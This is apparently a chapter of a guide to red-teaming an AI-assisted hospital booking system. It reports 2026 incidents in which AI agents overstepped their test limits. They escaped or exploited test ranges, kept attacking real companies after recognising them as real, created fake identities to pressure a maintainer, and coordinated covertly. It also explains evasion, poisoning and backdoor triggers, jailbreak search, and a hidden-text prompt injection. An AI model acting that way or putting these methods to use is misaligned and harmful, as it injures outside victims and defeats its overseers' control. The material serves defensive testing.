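Planners also decide how to word the testers' instructions. In the 2026 framing study, Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways instructions differ, including length, required expertise and time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the three levels named physical harm in general, loss of life, and step-by-step directions for making the poison ricin. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version and refined them with a standard automatic method. The researchers tried these prompts on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable responses,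 which another model scored out of ten. Scores of six or more counted as successes.

Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples, against 14.4 per cent when they did not. With an explicit definition of harm, 15.1 per cent succeeded, against 18.7 per cent without one. Short and long instructions (18.0 and 19.2 per cent) did better than medium ones (14.9 per cent). Averaged across harms, the success rate was 18.3 per cent for general instructions, 16.1 per cent for intermediate ones and 17.3 per cent for the most specific, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm and worst for the other two harms. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

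These effects are real but modest, and the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation. The researchers deliberately varied the harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other difference between those texts may explain the apparent effect of examples and definitions. The success rate also combines harms of different severity, and a recipe for ricin is harder to get than a vaguely dangerous answer. The main patterns held when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but all the scores came from one judge.

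The hospital should keep its definition of success despite these figures, because it can't score the exercise without one. It could give its testers a few sample letters and ask them to invent others, so that they don't simply copy the samples. Feffer and colleagues also recommend disclosing the instructions with the results. A later reader could then see, for example, that the testers found no privacy leaks because nobody had asked them to look for any.

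### The hospital's one-page plan

Rules of engagement turn these decisions into limits testers can follow. Some limits come from the law. Ofcom points out that testers in the UK can commit a crime by making a model produce child sexual abuse material, even if only to prove that it can. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that the team must be ready for a real attack during the exercise and must report an urgent, critical weakness at once instead of saving it for the report. The hospital's plan could look like this.

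| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Can these attackers change who gets seen first or read records they shouldn't, and do staff notice within one working day? |
| Assets | The fair order of appointments, patients' records, the classifier's accuracy and a working booking service |
| Boundary | Text extraction, classifier, training records, assistant, booking tool and clerks, in an isolated copy with invented patients |
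| Attacker 1: appointment broker | Can send letters through an outside practice and knows only what that practice sees. Succeeds if a patient still holds an unjustified early slot at the end of the working day. |
| Attacker 2: booking clerk | Has an ordinary login and knows the daily routine. Succeeds if the assistant shows or changes a record that the clerk's own account cannot open. |
| Attacker 3: extortionist | Has stolen the contractor's password, and with it full access to the classifier and training records. Succeeds if a retrained classifier passes the usual accuracy check but ranks at least 5 of 100 urgent chest-pain cases too low. |
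| Harmless user | A doctor who writes in poor English. The test fails if the same symptoms get a lower urgency class than in fluent notes. |
| Blue team's success | Staff spot an attack within one working day, find every affected booking and restore it. |
| Budget | Three testers for ten working days, two of them for open exploration, with up to 60 repeats of a promising letter in a second copy |
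| Forbidden | Using real patient data, touching the live system, attacking other organisations' computers, overloading the hosted model, and bribing or threatening staff |
| Stop at once if | A test letter or booking reaches the live system, the exercise delays real care, or anyone suspects a real attack |
| Authority | Exercise control alone stops and restarts the exercise. It tells the system owner the same day about any critical weakness that the live system shares. |

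The repeated attempts run on the second copy so that they don't reveal the broker to the blue team. Sixty nearly identical letters in one afternoon would alert even an inattentive team, and the hospital would learn little about whether anyone would notice two or three.

The thresholds are judgements, and the nurse should set the one for chest pain because she knows how much a delay matters. The hospital also needs a rule for weaknesses that the testers find but cannot exploit in ten days. *AI Security Priorities* lists this among the things a specification should clarify. For instance, if the assistant's account has permission to delete whole clinics, the red team should report it even if no letter has yet made the assistant do so.

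## Keeping the exercise inside its boundaries

The hospital's rules of engagement forbid its testers from touching the live booking system or anyone else's computers. Human testers usually notice when they are about to break such a rule, but a program attacking on their behalf may not. In 2026, several organisations found that AI agents in their tests had attacked real companies, in some cases months earlier. By September the matter had reached the US Senate, where Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

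The usual protection is a test range, an isolated copy of the system and its surroundings where attacks can run. Developers often use the word "sandbox" for the sealed computer in which an agent works. In the 2026 cases, some agents used an internet connection that the operators didn't know was open, some used one the operators had opened on purpose, and some broke out of a range that was meant to be closed. The accounts below leave out the technical details of the escapes.

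### An open connection that nobody had checked

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company during a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents across six of them. All six runs took place in or through ranges run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The models had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

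In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it concluded that the target was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

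Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in the same partner's evaluations. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in a wider scan and found nothing else as serious.

Other developers' models had used the same open connection. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website under the same false assurance, and Semafor reported that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The evidence about Google is second-hand. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at a security vendor, lists Google among four laboratories with disclosed cases and writes that Google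 took about four months to tell outsiders.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm's engineers had checked the invented company name but missed a little-known real domain. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a thousand supervised trial runs would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, whereas trying to open an outside web page from inside the range would have revealed it in seconds.

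Irregular now plans to recheck invented names before each run and to have people review more of what the models do. According to Semafor, it has also cut off internet access for the models it tests. Outsiders can't easily verify the fixes. One critic, Woodward, told The Record that the company's account gave no dates for them and named no one responsible, and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

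### A connection opened on purpose

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concerns a hacking challenge that seven models attempted a total of 122 times on two ranges. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

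In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

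The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding some. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time, and AISI will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Some prompts had wrongly led agents to conclude that they could not succeed without leaving the range. This explains only part of the behaviour, because other agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

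### A closed range that failed

OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, and the company had tested the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for solutions to the test. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages and divided up the work. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes a coordinated attack lasting several days.

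Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. One team saw forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about and let testing resume, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the May observations were.

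The tasks also added to the pressure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised channel were among those 198.

OpenAI has since added barriers meant to stop a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet. It is building automated attacks to test those barriers continuously, and it requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

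### Whether clearer instructions would have been enough

Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but OpenAI notes that it did not say how the agents could use the internet.

Later findings make instructions look like a weaker safeguard. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports results that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people unconnected with the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other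 models. These replays can't show how often a model would do this from other points or in other tests, but they suggest that operators shouldn't rely on a scope statement to restrain a model they haven't tested.

The risk to the hospital is smaller. The laboratories and AISI were testing models on hacking tasks with safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A runaway agent is unlikely when three testers are writing letters with some help from a commercial model. The booking assistant could more easily cause harm by texting a real patient about an invented appointment.

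### Preparing the range

The fullest public advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such test environments. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but much of it suits a hospital too.

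The hospital's technicians first list everything its booking system connects to: the hosted language model, the text-message service, the mail link to outside practices, the contractor's server and the live patient records. Of these, the range needs only the hosted model. For the text-message and mail services, the technicians install dummies that accept and record each message but send nothing. The hospital and the contractor sign the same description of the set-up, because Anthropic and Irregular had each misunderstood what the other was providing.

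Before the first attack, someone who didn't build the range checks that it is isolated by trying to reach an outside website, the live booking system and the mail server from every machine in it. Every attempt should fail, and the logs should record each failure. The hospital repeats the check after every change to the range, because a technician who opens a connection to install an update may forget to close it. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but using AI systems only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm a critical system.

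Invented names also need checking. The broker's practice should have an email address under a domain ending that internet standards reserve for testing, so that nobody can register the domain. Invented patients need phone numbers that can't belong to anyone. Staff create new passwords for the range and confirm that the live system rejects them. If someone tries one of these passwords on the live system during the exercise, either a tester has made a mistake or something has escaped from the range.

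NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting outgoing traffic to a strict list of permitted destinations and a single monitored gateway. The hospital's list has one entry, the hosted model. That connection carries text to another company, which is one more reason to keep real letters out of the range. The testers also tell any attacking program truthfully what it can reach and what it must leave alone. They run one ordinary referral from start to finish to confirm that the booking tool works, so that no program spends the night trying to work around a fault in the range.

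### Watching, stopping and telling outsiders

The gateway sends its logs to a computer outside the range, where neither the testers nor their programs can alter them. Irregular found such logs hard to monitor because models in a hacking test produce suspicious activity all the time, so ordinary alarms flag the permitted attacks as well. An alarm based on destination avoids much of this difficulty because the hospital doesn't have to decide whether a connection to an address that isn't on the list looks malicious.

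Exercise control has sole authority to stop the exercise, but it also needs a reliable way to do so. Its members practise cutting the gateway, cancelling the key to the hosted model and shutting down the machines. If programs run overnight, either a named person must be awake or an automatic cut-off must be in place. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The hospital could cut the connection first and investigate afterwards, since stopping an exercise for an hour does very little harm.

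The US agencies define a control incident as a significant action that no operator or adversary directed an agent to take, so an action caused by a prompt injection doesn't count. But if the broker's letter made the assistant contact a real patient, that patient would be just as confused. The hospital's stop rule should therefore cover any unplanned contact with the outside, whatever caused it.

Restarting deserves as much care, as OpenAI's experience in early July shows. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, list of permitted destinations and shutdown mechanisms all work before agents run again. At the hospital, exercise control should also ask everyone involved whether they have seen anything odd since the exercise began.

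The plan for telling outsiders needs names and phone numbers before the first attack. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations within days of finding the incidents, but the earliest dated from April, so most of the delay came before anyone looked. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem. OpenAI learned of its own model's part on 3 August, six days later. The hospital could promise to call an affected patient or practice the same day, and the company that hosts the model within one working day. It should also give neighbouring practices a number to ring if they receive a strange message. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this kind of channel for incoming reports, although Parnes argues that their guidance still leaves victims exposed.

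### Realism against safety

Irregular defends allowing some internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. AISI left its connection open for the same reason. The open connection was also useful because it let AISI see, for the first time, an agent try to deceive real people in this way.

But the people who bore the risk had never agreed to take part. Open access can also spoil the measurement, because an agent that finds the answer on someone else's server hasn't shown that it can solve the task. Some of this behaviour also appears in simulations, where there are no real victims. Kumari reports that other models carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in AISI's simulated tests. It is uncertain whether an agent that believes it is in a simulation would do the same to a target it considered real.

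A sealed range can mislead in other ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run. However, the range had no security staff to respond, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. It also had no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most organisations and often makes an attacker's work easier. The models can defeat these particular defences, but the result doesn't show how likely they would be to succeed against a real company.

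Bringing the missing realism into the range is usually safer than connecting the range to outside systems. Testers can copy tools and web pages into it in advance, and hospital staff can play the outside practices. The clerks should handle a normal day's load of about 300 invented letters, because people with only ten letters to read will notice the broker too easily. Some questions will remain, such as whether the real mail system strips white text before a letter arrives. A technician can answer that one without an attack by sending a harmless letter with a line of white text to an unused hospital mailbox and checking what arrives.

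## How red teams attack models, data and language-model agents

Once the range has passed its isolation checks, the red team can start attacking. The attackers in the hospital's plan want wrong results, a disrupted service or information they have no right to see. These aims are old in computer security, and *Odyssey*, a MITRE report (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), shows that attacks on machine learning lead to the same kinds of damage as attacks on other software. But the routes are different: an attacker can change what a model reads, the data it learns from or the model file itself, and each route needs different access.

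Red teams can slow a model down with sponge examples, which are inputs of normal length that take far more time or energy to process than others. The hospital's rules forbid overloading the hosted model, so the testers can try these only on the classifier.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker controls only the input and wants the model to misclassify something that a person would still classify correctly. Let x be the input, y the right answer and L the model's error, a number that grows as the output moves away from y. The attacker looks for the change d that makes L(x + d, y) as large as possible without changing any feature by more than a limit e. The limit keeps the change small enough that y is still the right answer.

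The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a simplified urgency classifier has four features, scaled so that one unit is a typical difference between patients. The weights are 0.8 for symptom duration, -0.5 for pain, 0.3 for normal results in recent tests and 0.4 for ability to exercise. A score above zero means "routine" and a score below zero means "urgent".

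The broker's client scores 0.9. To lower the score as fast as possible, the broker reduces each feature that has a positive weight by e and raises pain by e. Each change lowers the score by e times the size of the weight, so together they lower it by e × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 2e. The score reaches the boundary at e = 0.45, and any larger change makes the patient urgent. A nurse might notice that four features have each shifted by nearly half a typical difference.

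With 1,000 features and weights of size 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 100, so e = 0.009 is enough. Nobody would notice a change that small, as it is less than a hundredth of a typical difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.03 (0.1 × 0.009 × √1,000). A classifier that copes well with typing errors may therefore still be easy to attack.

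Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which rose to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction increased the error. For deep networks, they chose the direction using the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each pixel, instead of the weights. One network then misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

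They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this explanation. It reports that a network's output is not linear between a normal input and its altered version, and is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method still works on deep networks, but the hospital can't use the sum of the weights to predict how large a change a deep classifier will withstand.

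The broker doesn't know the model's weights. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), an attacker who sees only the final class can still find the model's decision boundary by trial and error, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also craft an input that fools a substitute model and hope that it fools the real one. Each of the broker's queries is a letter, and 1,000 letters is more than the hospital receives in three days of referral post.

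Medical records are also harder to adjust than pictures. The broker can't change a patient's age by 0.009 units, and replacing a word may change the meaning. NIST notes the same difficulty with network traffic, where methods designed for images produce inputs that could not exist. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. Winder and colleagues describe researchers who got malicious software past a machine-learning detector by adding strings of text that didn't affect what the software did.

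The hospital's testers should therefore start with reordered symptoms, synonyms and harmless padding. They can also use the classifier's weights to look for worse cases, but they should report those cases separately because the broker cannot access the weights.

The attack works if the classifier gives the two versions of the letter different classes but a nurse who read both would give them the same one. A letter that invents crushing chest pain would fool the nurse too. That is ordinary fraud, which a more robust classifier would not prevent.

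### Poisoning and hidden triggers

A poisoning attack changes what a model learns. The attacker may want to make the model perform worse in general, make it fail on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular trigger appears in the input. The attacker needs a way to get material into the training data and, for a backdoor, usually also a way to get the trigger into a later input.

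With the contractor's password, the extortionist targeting the hospital could plant a backdoor in the classifier. He would pick a phrase that never occurs in ordinary referrals, add it to some urgent chest-pain records, and relabel those records as routine. At the next quarterly retraining, the classifier would learn to treat the phrase as strong evidence that a case can wait. After that, including the phrase in an urgent patient's referral letter could move the patient down the list.

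The broker can mount a weaker version of this attack. His letters may become training records, but a nurse chooses their labels. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not the labels.

The testers check whether the backdoor works by submitting pairs of records that differ only in whether they contain the phrase. The backdoor works if the model classifies the two records in each pair differently while its accuracy on ordinary records stays the same. The testers should also try similar phrases to see how precise the trigger is. The contractor's usual accuracy check would miss the backdoor because none of its records contains the phrase.

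Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, since poisoning requires some control over training. NIST lists three targets: Gmail's spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016. All three kept learning from material that outsiders sent in. The hospital's classifier also learns from such material, but only every three months.

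A red team will struggle to find poisoned data that somebody else has planted. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that this is very hard without the training data, although testers can confirm a particular backdoor once they suspect it. The hospital will learn more by poisoning a copy of the records itself and seeing whether the contractor's checks catch it.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, challenged the view that large models are fairly safe from poisoning. Large models had seemed fairly safe because researchers usually described poison as a share of the training data, and a fixed share of a very large dataset is a huge number of documents. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters,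 the numbers that training adjusts. They trained every size on about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, so at this ratio the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken.

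The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

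The backdoor in the study triggered a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The study therefore did not show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial assistant.

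Hu, Hu and colleagues later tested some of these open points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker in response to a trigger. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rate per attempt was lower. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger.

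A backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but the 0.1 per cent of documents that were poisoned came to about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. A run with 20 times as many reached only 0.8 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between runs. The figure of 250 documents for gibberish should not be applied to agents' actions. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a higher figure for fine-tuning too and, like the 2025 study, found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the model learned no hidden tool call from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49 per cent of the data.

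The attacker also has to get documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments on public web pages would get in by simulating the process, without posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. Of the comments they inserted in the simulation, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the quality filters. The combined rate is about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting could do.

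The evidence on whether larger models resist poisoning better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors worked better as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models lost more of that preference in later training. The results may differ because a fixed command behaves differently from a general preference. Neither paper tested models as large as the leading commercial ones, so the hospital can't use them to infer how exposed its hosted model is.

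The testers can measure directly how many altered records an attack on the classifier needs. They plant 10, 50 and then 250 altered records in separate copies of the training data, retrain the classifier several times on each copy, and report the smallest number that works.

### Copying the model and probing its training data

In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy a model. He must be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. He collects realistic inputs, records the model's answers and trains his own model on the pairs. In their conference slides, *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi call this the most fundamental attack and recommend it "all the time". Once the attacker has a copy, he can prepare other attacks on his own computer, where no one else sees his failed attempts.

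The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much each answer reveals. The simplified urgency classifier has four weights and perhaps a constant. If it shows the exact score, each query gives one equation, so five well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all five numbers. If it shows only the class, each answer reveals only which side of the boundary the patient is on, and the attacker needs many more queries.

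According to NIST, researchers first stole models, including simple classifiers and neural networks, from several online services. NIST adds that an exact copy is impossible in general, so attackers settle for a model that behaves similarly. The testers can measure success by comparing the copy's answers with the original's on new records. They should also check whether an evasion that fools the copy fools the original, because the broker would want the copy for finding such evasions.

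In membership inference, the attacker tries only to find out whether the model trained on a particular person's record. The attack works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on. Error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. If that probability is 0.95 for one record and 0.72 for another, the errors are about 0.05 and 0.33. When the average error on training records is 0.1, an attacker using that average as a cutoff guesses that the first record was in the training data and the second was not.

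Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on statistics from genetic data. At the hospital, a correct guess would reveal only that somebody was once referred there, but it would reveal a diagnosis if the model had been trained on patients with one rare disease.

To test for this, the contractor can supply 500 training records and 500 similar records that it never used. If the attacker identifies 50 of the first group and 5 of the second as training records, the classifier is leaking information. If the counts are 50 and 48, the attacker is guessing.

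In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. In a well-known case, researchers recovered a recognisable face from a face-recognition model. That harmed privacy because each class was one person. The urgency classifier's classes are levels of urgency, so the same method would produce something like a typical urgent patient, and the testers can give model inversion low priority.

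### Tampering with the supply chain

An attacker may not need to influence training if he can alter a part of the system before it reaches the hospital. He needs access to a part that the hospital or its contractor trusts, such as a software library, a ready-made model or the training program. The normal update process then installs the altered part, and the change takes effect with the system's own permissions.

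NIST describes a research attack on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. By manipulating this randomness, an attacker could lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes without changing any training records. Attacks can also come through ordinary software packages. Anthropic found that a package Claude Mythos 5 had published during a test ran on 15 real systems.

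The hospital's extortionist could replace the finished classifier instead of tampering with the training records. To test this in the range, the red team replaces the quarterly model file with a version that assigns one invented patient an unmistakably unusual class. If that patient gets that class, the hospital has installed the altered file. The testers should also record whether any check detected the change and whether anyone acted on it.

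### Jailbreaks by repeated search

A jailbreaker usually needs only a chat window to get a forbidden answer. A systematic search for a jailbreak works like an evasion attack, except that the attacker changes words instead of features and is limited in how many queries he can send, not in how much he can change the input. He sends several versions of a forbidden request and scores each answer by how close it comes to his goal. He then alters the best versions and tries again until one succeeds or he runs out of queries.

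The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts the alterations into two groups. The first sets the model's safety training against another instruction, such as a request to play a role. The second puts the request in a form that the safeguards don't recognise, such as a code or an unusual language. NIST cites a case in which chatbots refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the attacker drew the word with keyboard characters.

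Red teams may get a model to comply with a request it almost always refuses by repeating the request thousands of times. A search that learns from its failures should need fewer attempts. Long conversations need their own tests. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that limits that hold in the first message may fail by the tenth.

A jailbreak has worked only if the answer contains the forbidden material and that material is correct. A model can answer without refusing and still produce something useless or invented, so somebody who knows the subject has to check the answer, ideally without spreading the material.

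### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection targets the application around the model. For example, a developer writes standing instructions for a booking assistant, and the application joins them to the user's message in a single text. The model has learned to follow instructions, but nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions have authority.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text himself. The hospital's clerk might first try to get the assistant to reveal its standing instructions, which could show him which tools and limits to target. The testers should compare any leaked text with the original, because a model can make up convincing instructions. The clerk might then try to override a limit. In the Japanese trial on a staff chatbot, falsely claiming to be conducting a security audit was one tactic that worked.

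The clerk succeeds if the assistant shows him a record that his account cannot open. This can happen because the model did not follow its instructions or because the search function returned a record that the model should never have received. The OWASP AI Exchange's test separates these causes by running the search without the model. The testers run a query as a user who is allowed to read a document and confirm that it appears, then run the same query as a user who is not allowed to read it. If the second search returns any part of the document, the system has failed, even if the model does not use it.

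An attacker can carry out an indirect injection without an account by putting text where the model will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a referral letter. Microsoft's testers used this method in the operation that copied private user data out of a system.

### One hostile letter, from mailbox to booking

The testers send the broker's letter, with its sentence in white type, through the same intake as any other letter.

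First, the software extracts the letter's text. If the letter is a digital document, the software probably extracts the white sentence with the rest, without its colour. The model then receives it as ordinary text, although a clerk who looks at the page sees nothing unusual. If the letter is a scan, the sentence may be lost at this step.

The software adds the text to the patient's record, and the classifier assigns a class. The testers write the class down because the extra sentence might change it. The patient could then get an early slot through evasion, even if the assistant did not follow the hidden instruction.

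Next, the application assembles the assistant's input from the standing instructions, the class and the letter. Some applications include only the passages that seem relevant, so the sentence can be left out at this step too. The testers therefore read the complete input in the logs before they judge the model.

The model can't change a booking directly, so it then outputs a short structured request that names a function, such as "move appointment", and gives the patient's number and the new time. The application recognises this as a tool call and passes it on.

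The booking tool confirms that the assistant's account may move appointments and accepts the request. Nothing in the request shows that a letter prompted it. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send forged requests straight to the tool as well. A limit that exists only in the standing instructions won't stop a request caused by an injection.

The tool changes the database, and another patient may lose the slot. The testers check the database for this change because the assistant may claim to have moved an appointment without doing it. Under the hospital's plan, the broker succeeds only if his client still holds the slot at the end of the working day.

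If the testers send 20 such letters, the invented results might look like this.

| Step | Where the testers look | Letters that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Extracted text, next to the page | 20 |
| Assembly of the input | Complete input sent to the hosted model | 18 |
| Model's output | Request to move this patient's appointment | 9 |
| Booking tool | The tool's log and the database | 9 |
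| End of the working day | The database again | 7 |

The attack success rate is 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent. The intermediate counts are more useful for deciding what to repair. The model resisted half of the letters that reached it, but the booking tool stopped none of the model's nine requests, and staff reversed only two of the nine bookings.

The testers also need 20 letters that are identical but lack the hidden sentence. If three of those patients get early slots too, the testers can't attribute all seven early slots to the sentence. Because the hostile letter stays in the patient's record, the assistant may read it again weeks later during another task. The team should run such a task in the range before it counts a letter as harmless.

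### What human, scripted and model-driven attackers find

A person, a fixed script or another language model could have written those letters. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists manual testing, automated tools and AI agents as options but does not compare what each finds. Most of the evidence for such a comparison comes from exercises that had other purposes.

People find weaknesses that depend on knowing how an organisation works. A tester who spends a morning with the clerks may learn that they rarely question a change that mentions a consultant's request, and write a letter that exploits this. In the Japanese trial, the testers had to devise a procedure during the test to discover that the chatbot might reveal its standing instructions. People also think of simple tricks, like the cropped images that got past the fraudulent-page detector. But people are slow and get tired, and they seldom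 repeat an attack often enough to measure its success rate.

A script can check for known weaknesses in many places. It could combine ten wordings, five types of letter and four ways of hiding text, and send all 200 letters overnight. The hospital can run the same script next month and compare the results. A script especially suits the search test, because the right answer is fixed and no model is involved. It will miss whatever its author didn't list, and it won't detect when all 200 letters fail for the same trivial reason.

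A model-driven attacker can read a failed attempt and write a different one, hundreds of times, so it is good at finding unusual wordings and long sequences of steps. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's range in 2026 combined several previously unknown software flaws, which no list of ready-made attacks would have contained. Through the same persistence, they also got into another company's systems. A model-driven attacker also gets better at whatever its judge rewards. If the judge only reads the assistant's replies, the attacker may learn to produce replies that make the attack sound successful when no appointment has been moved.

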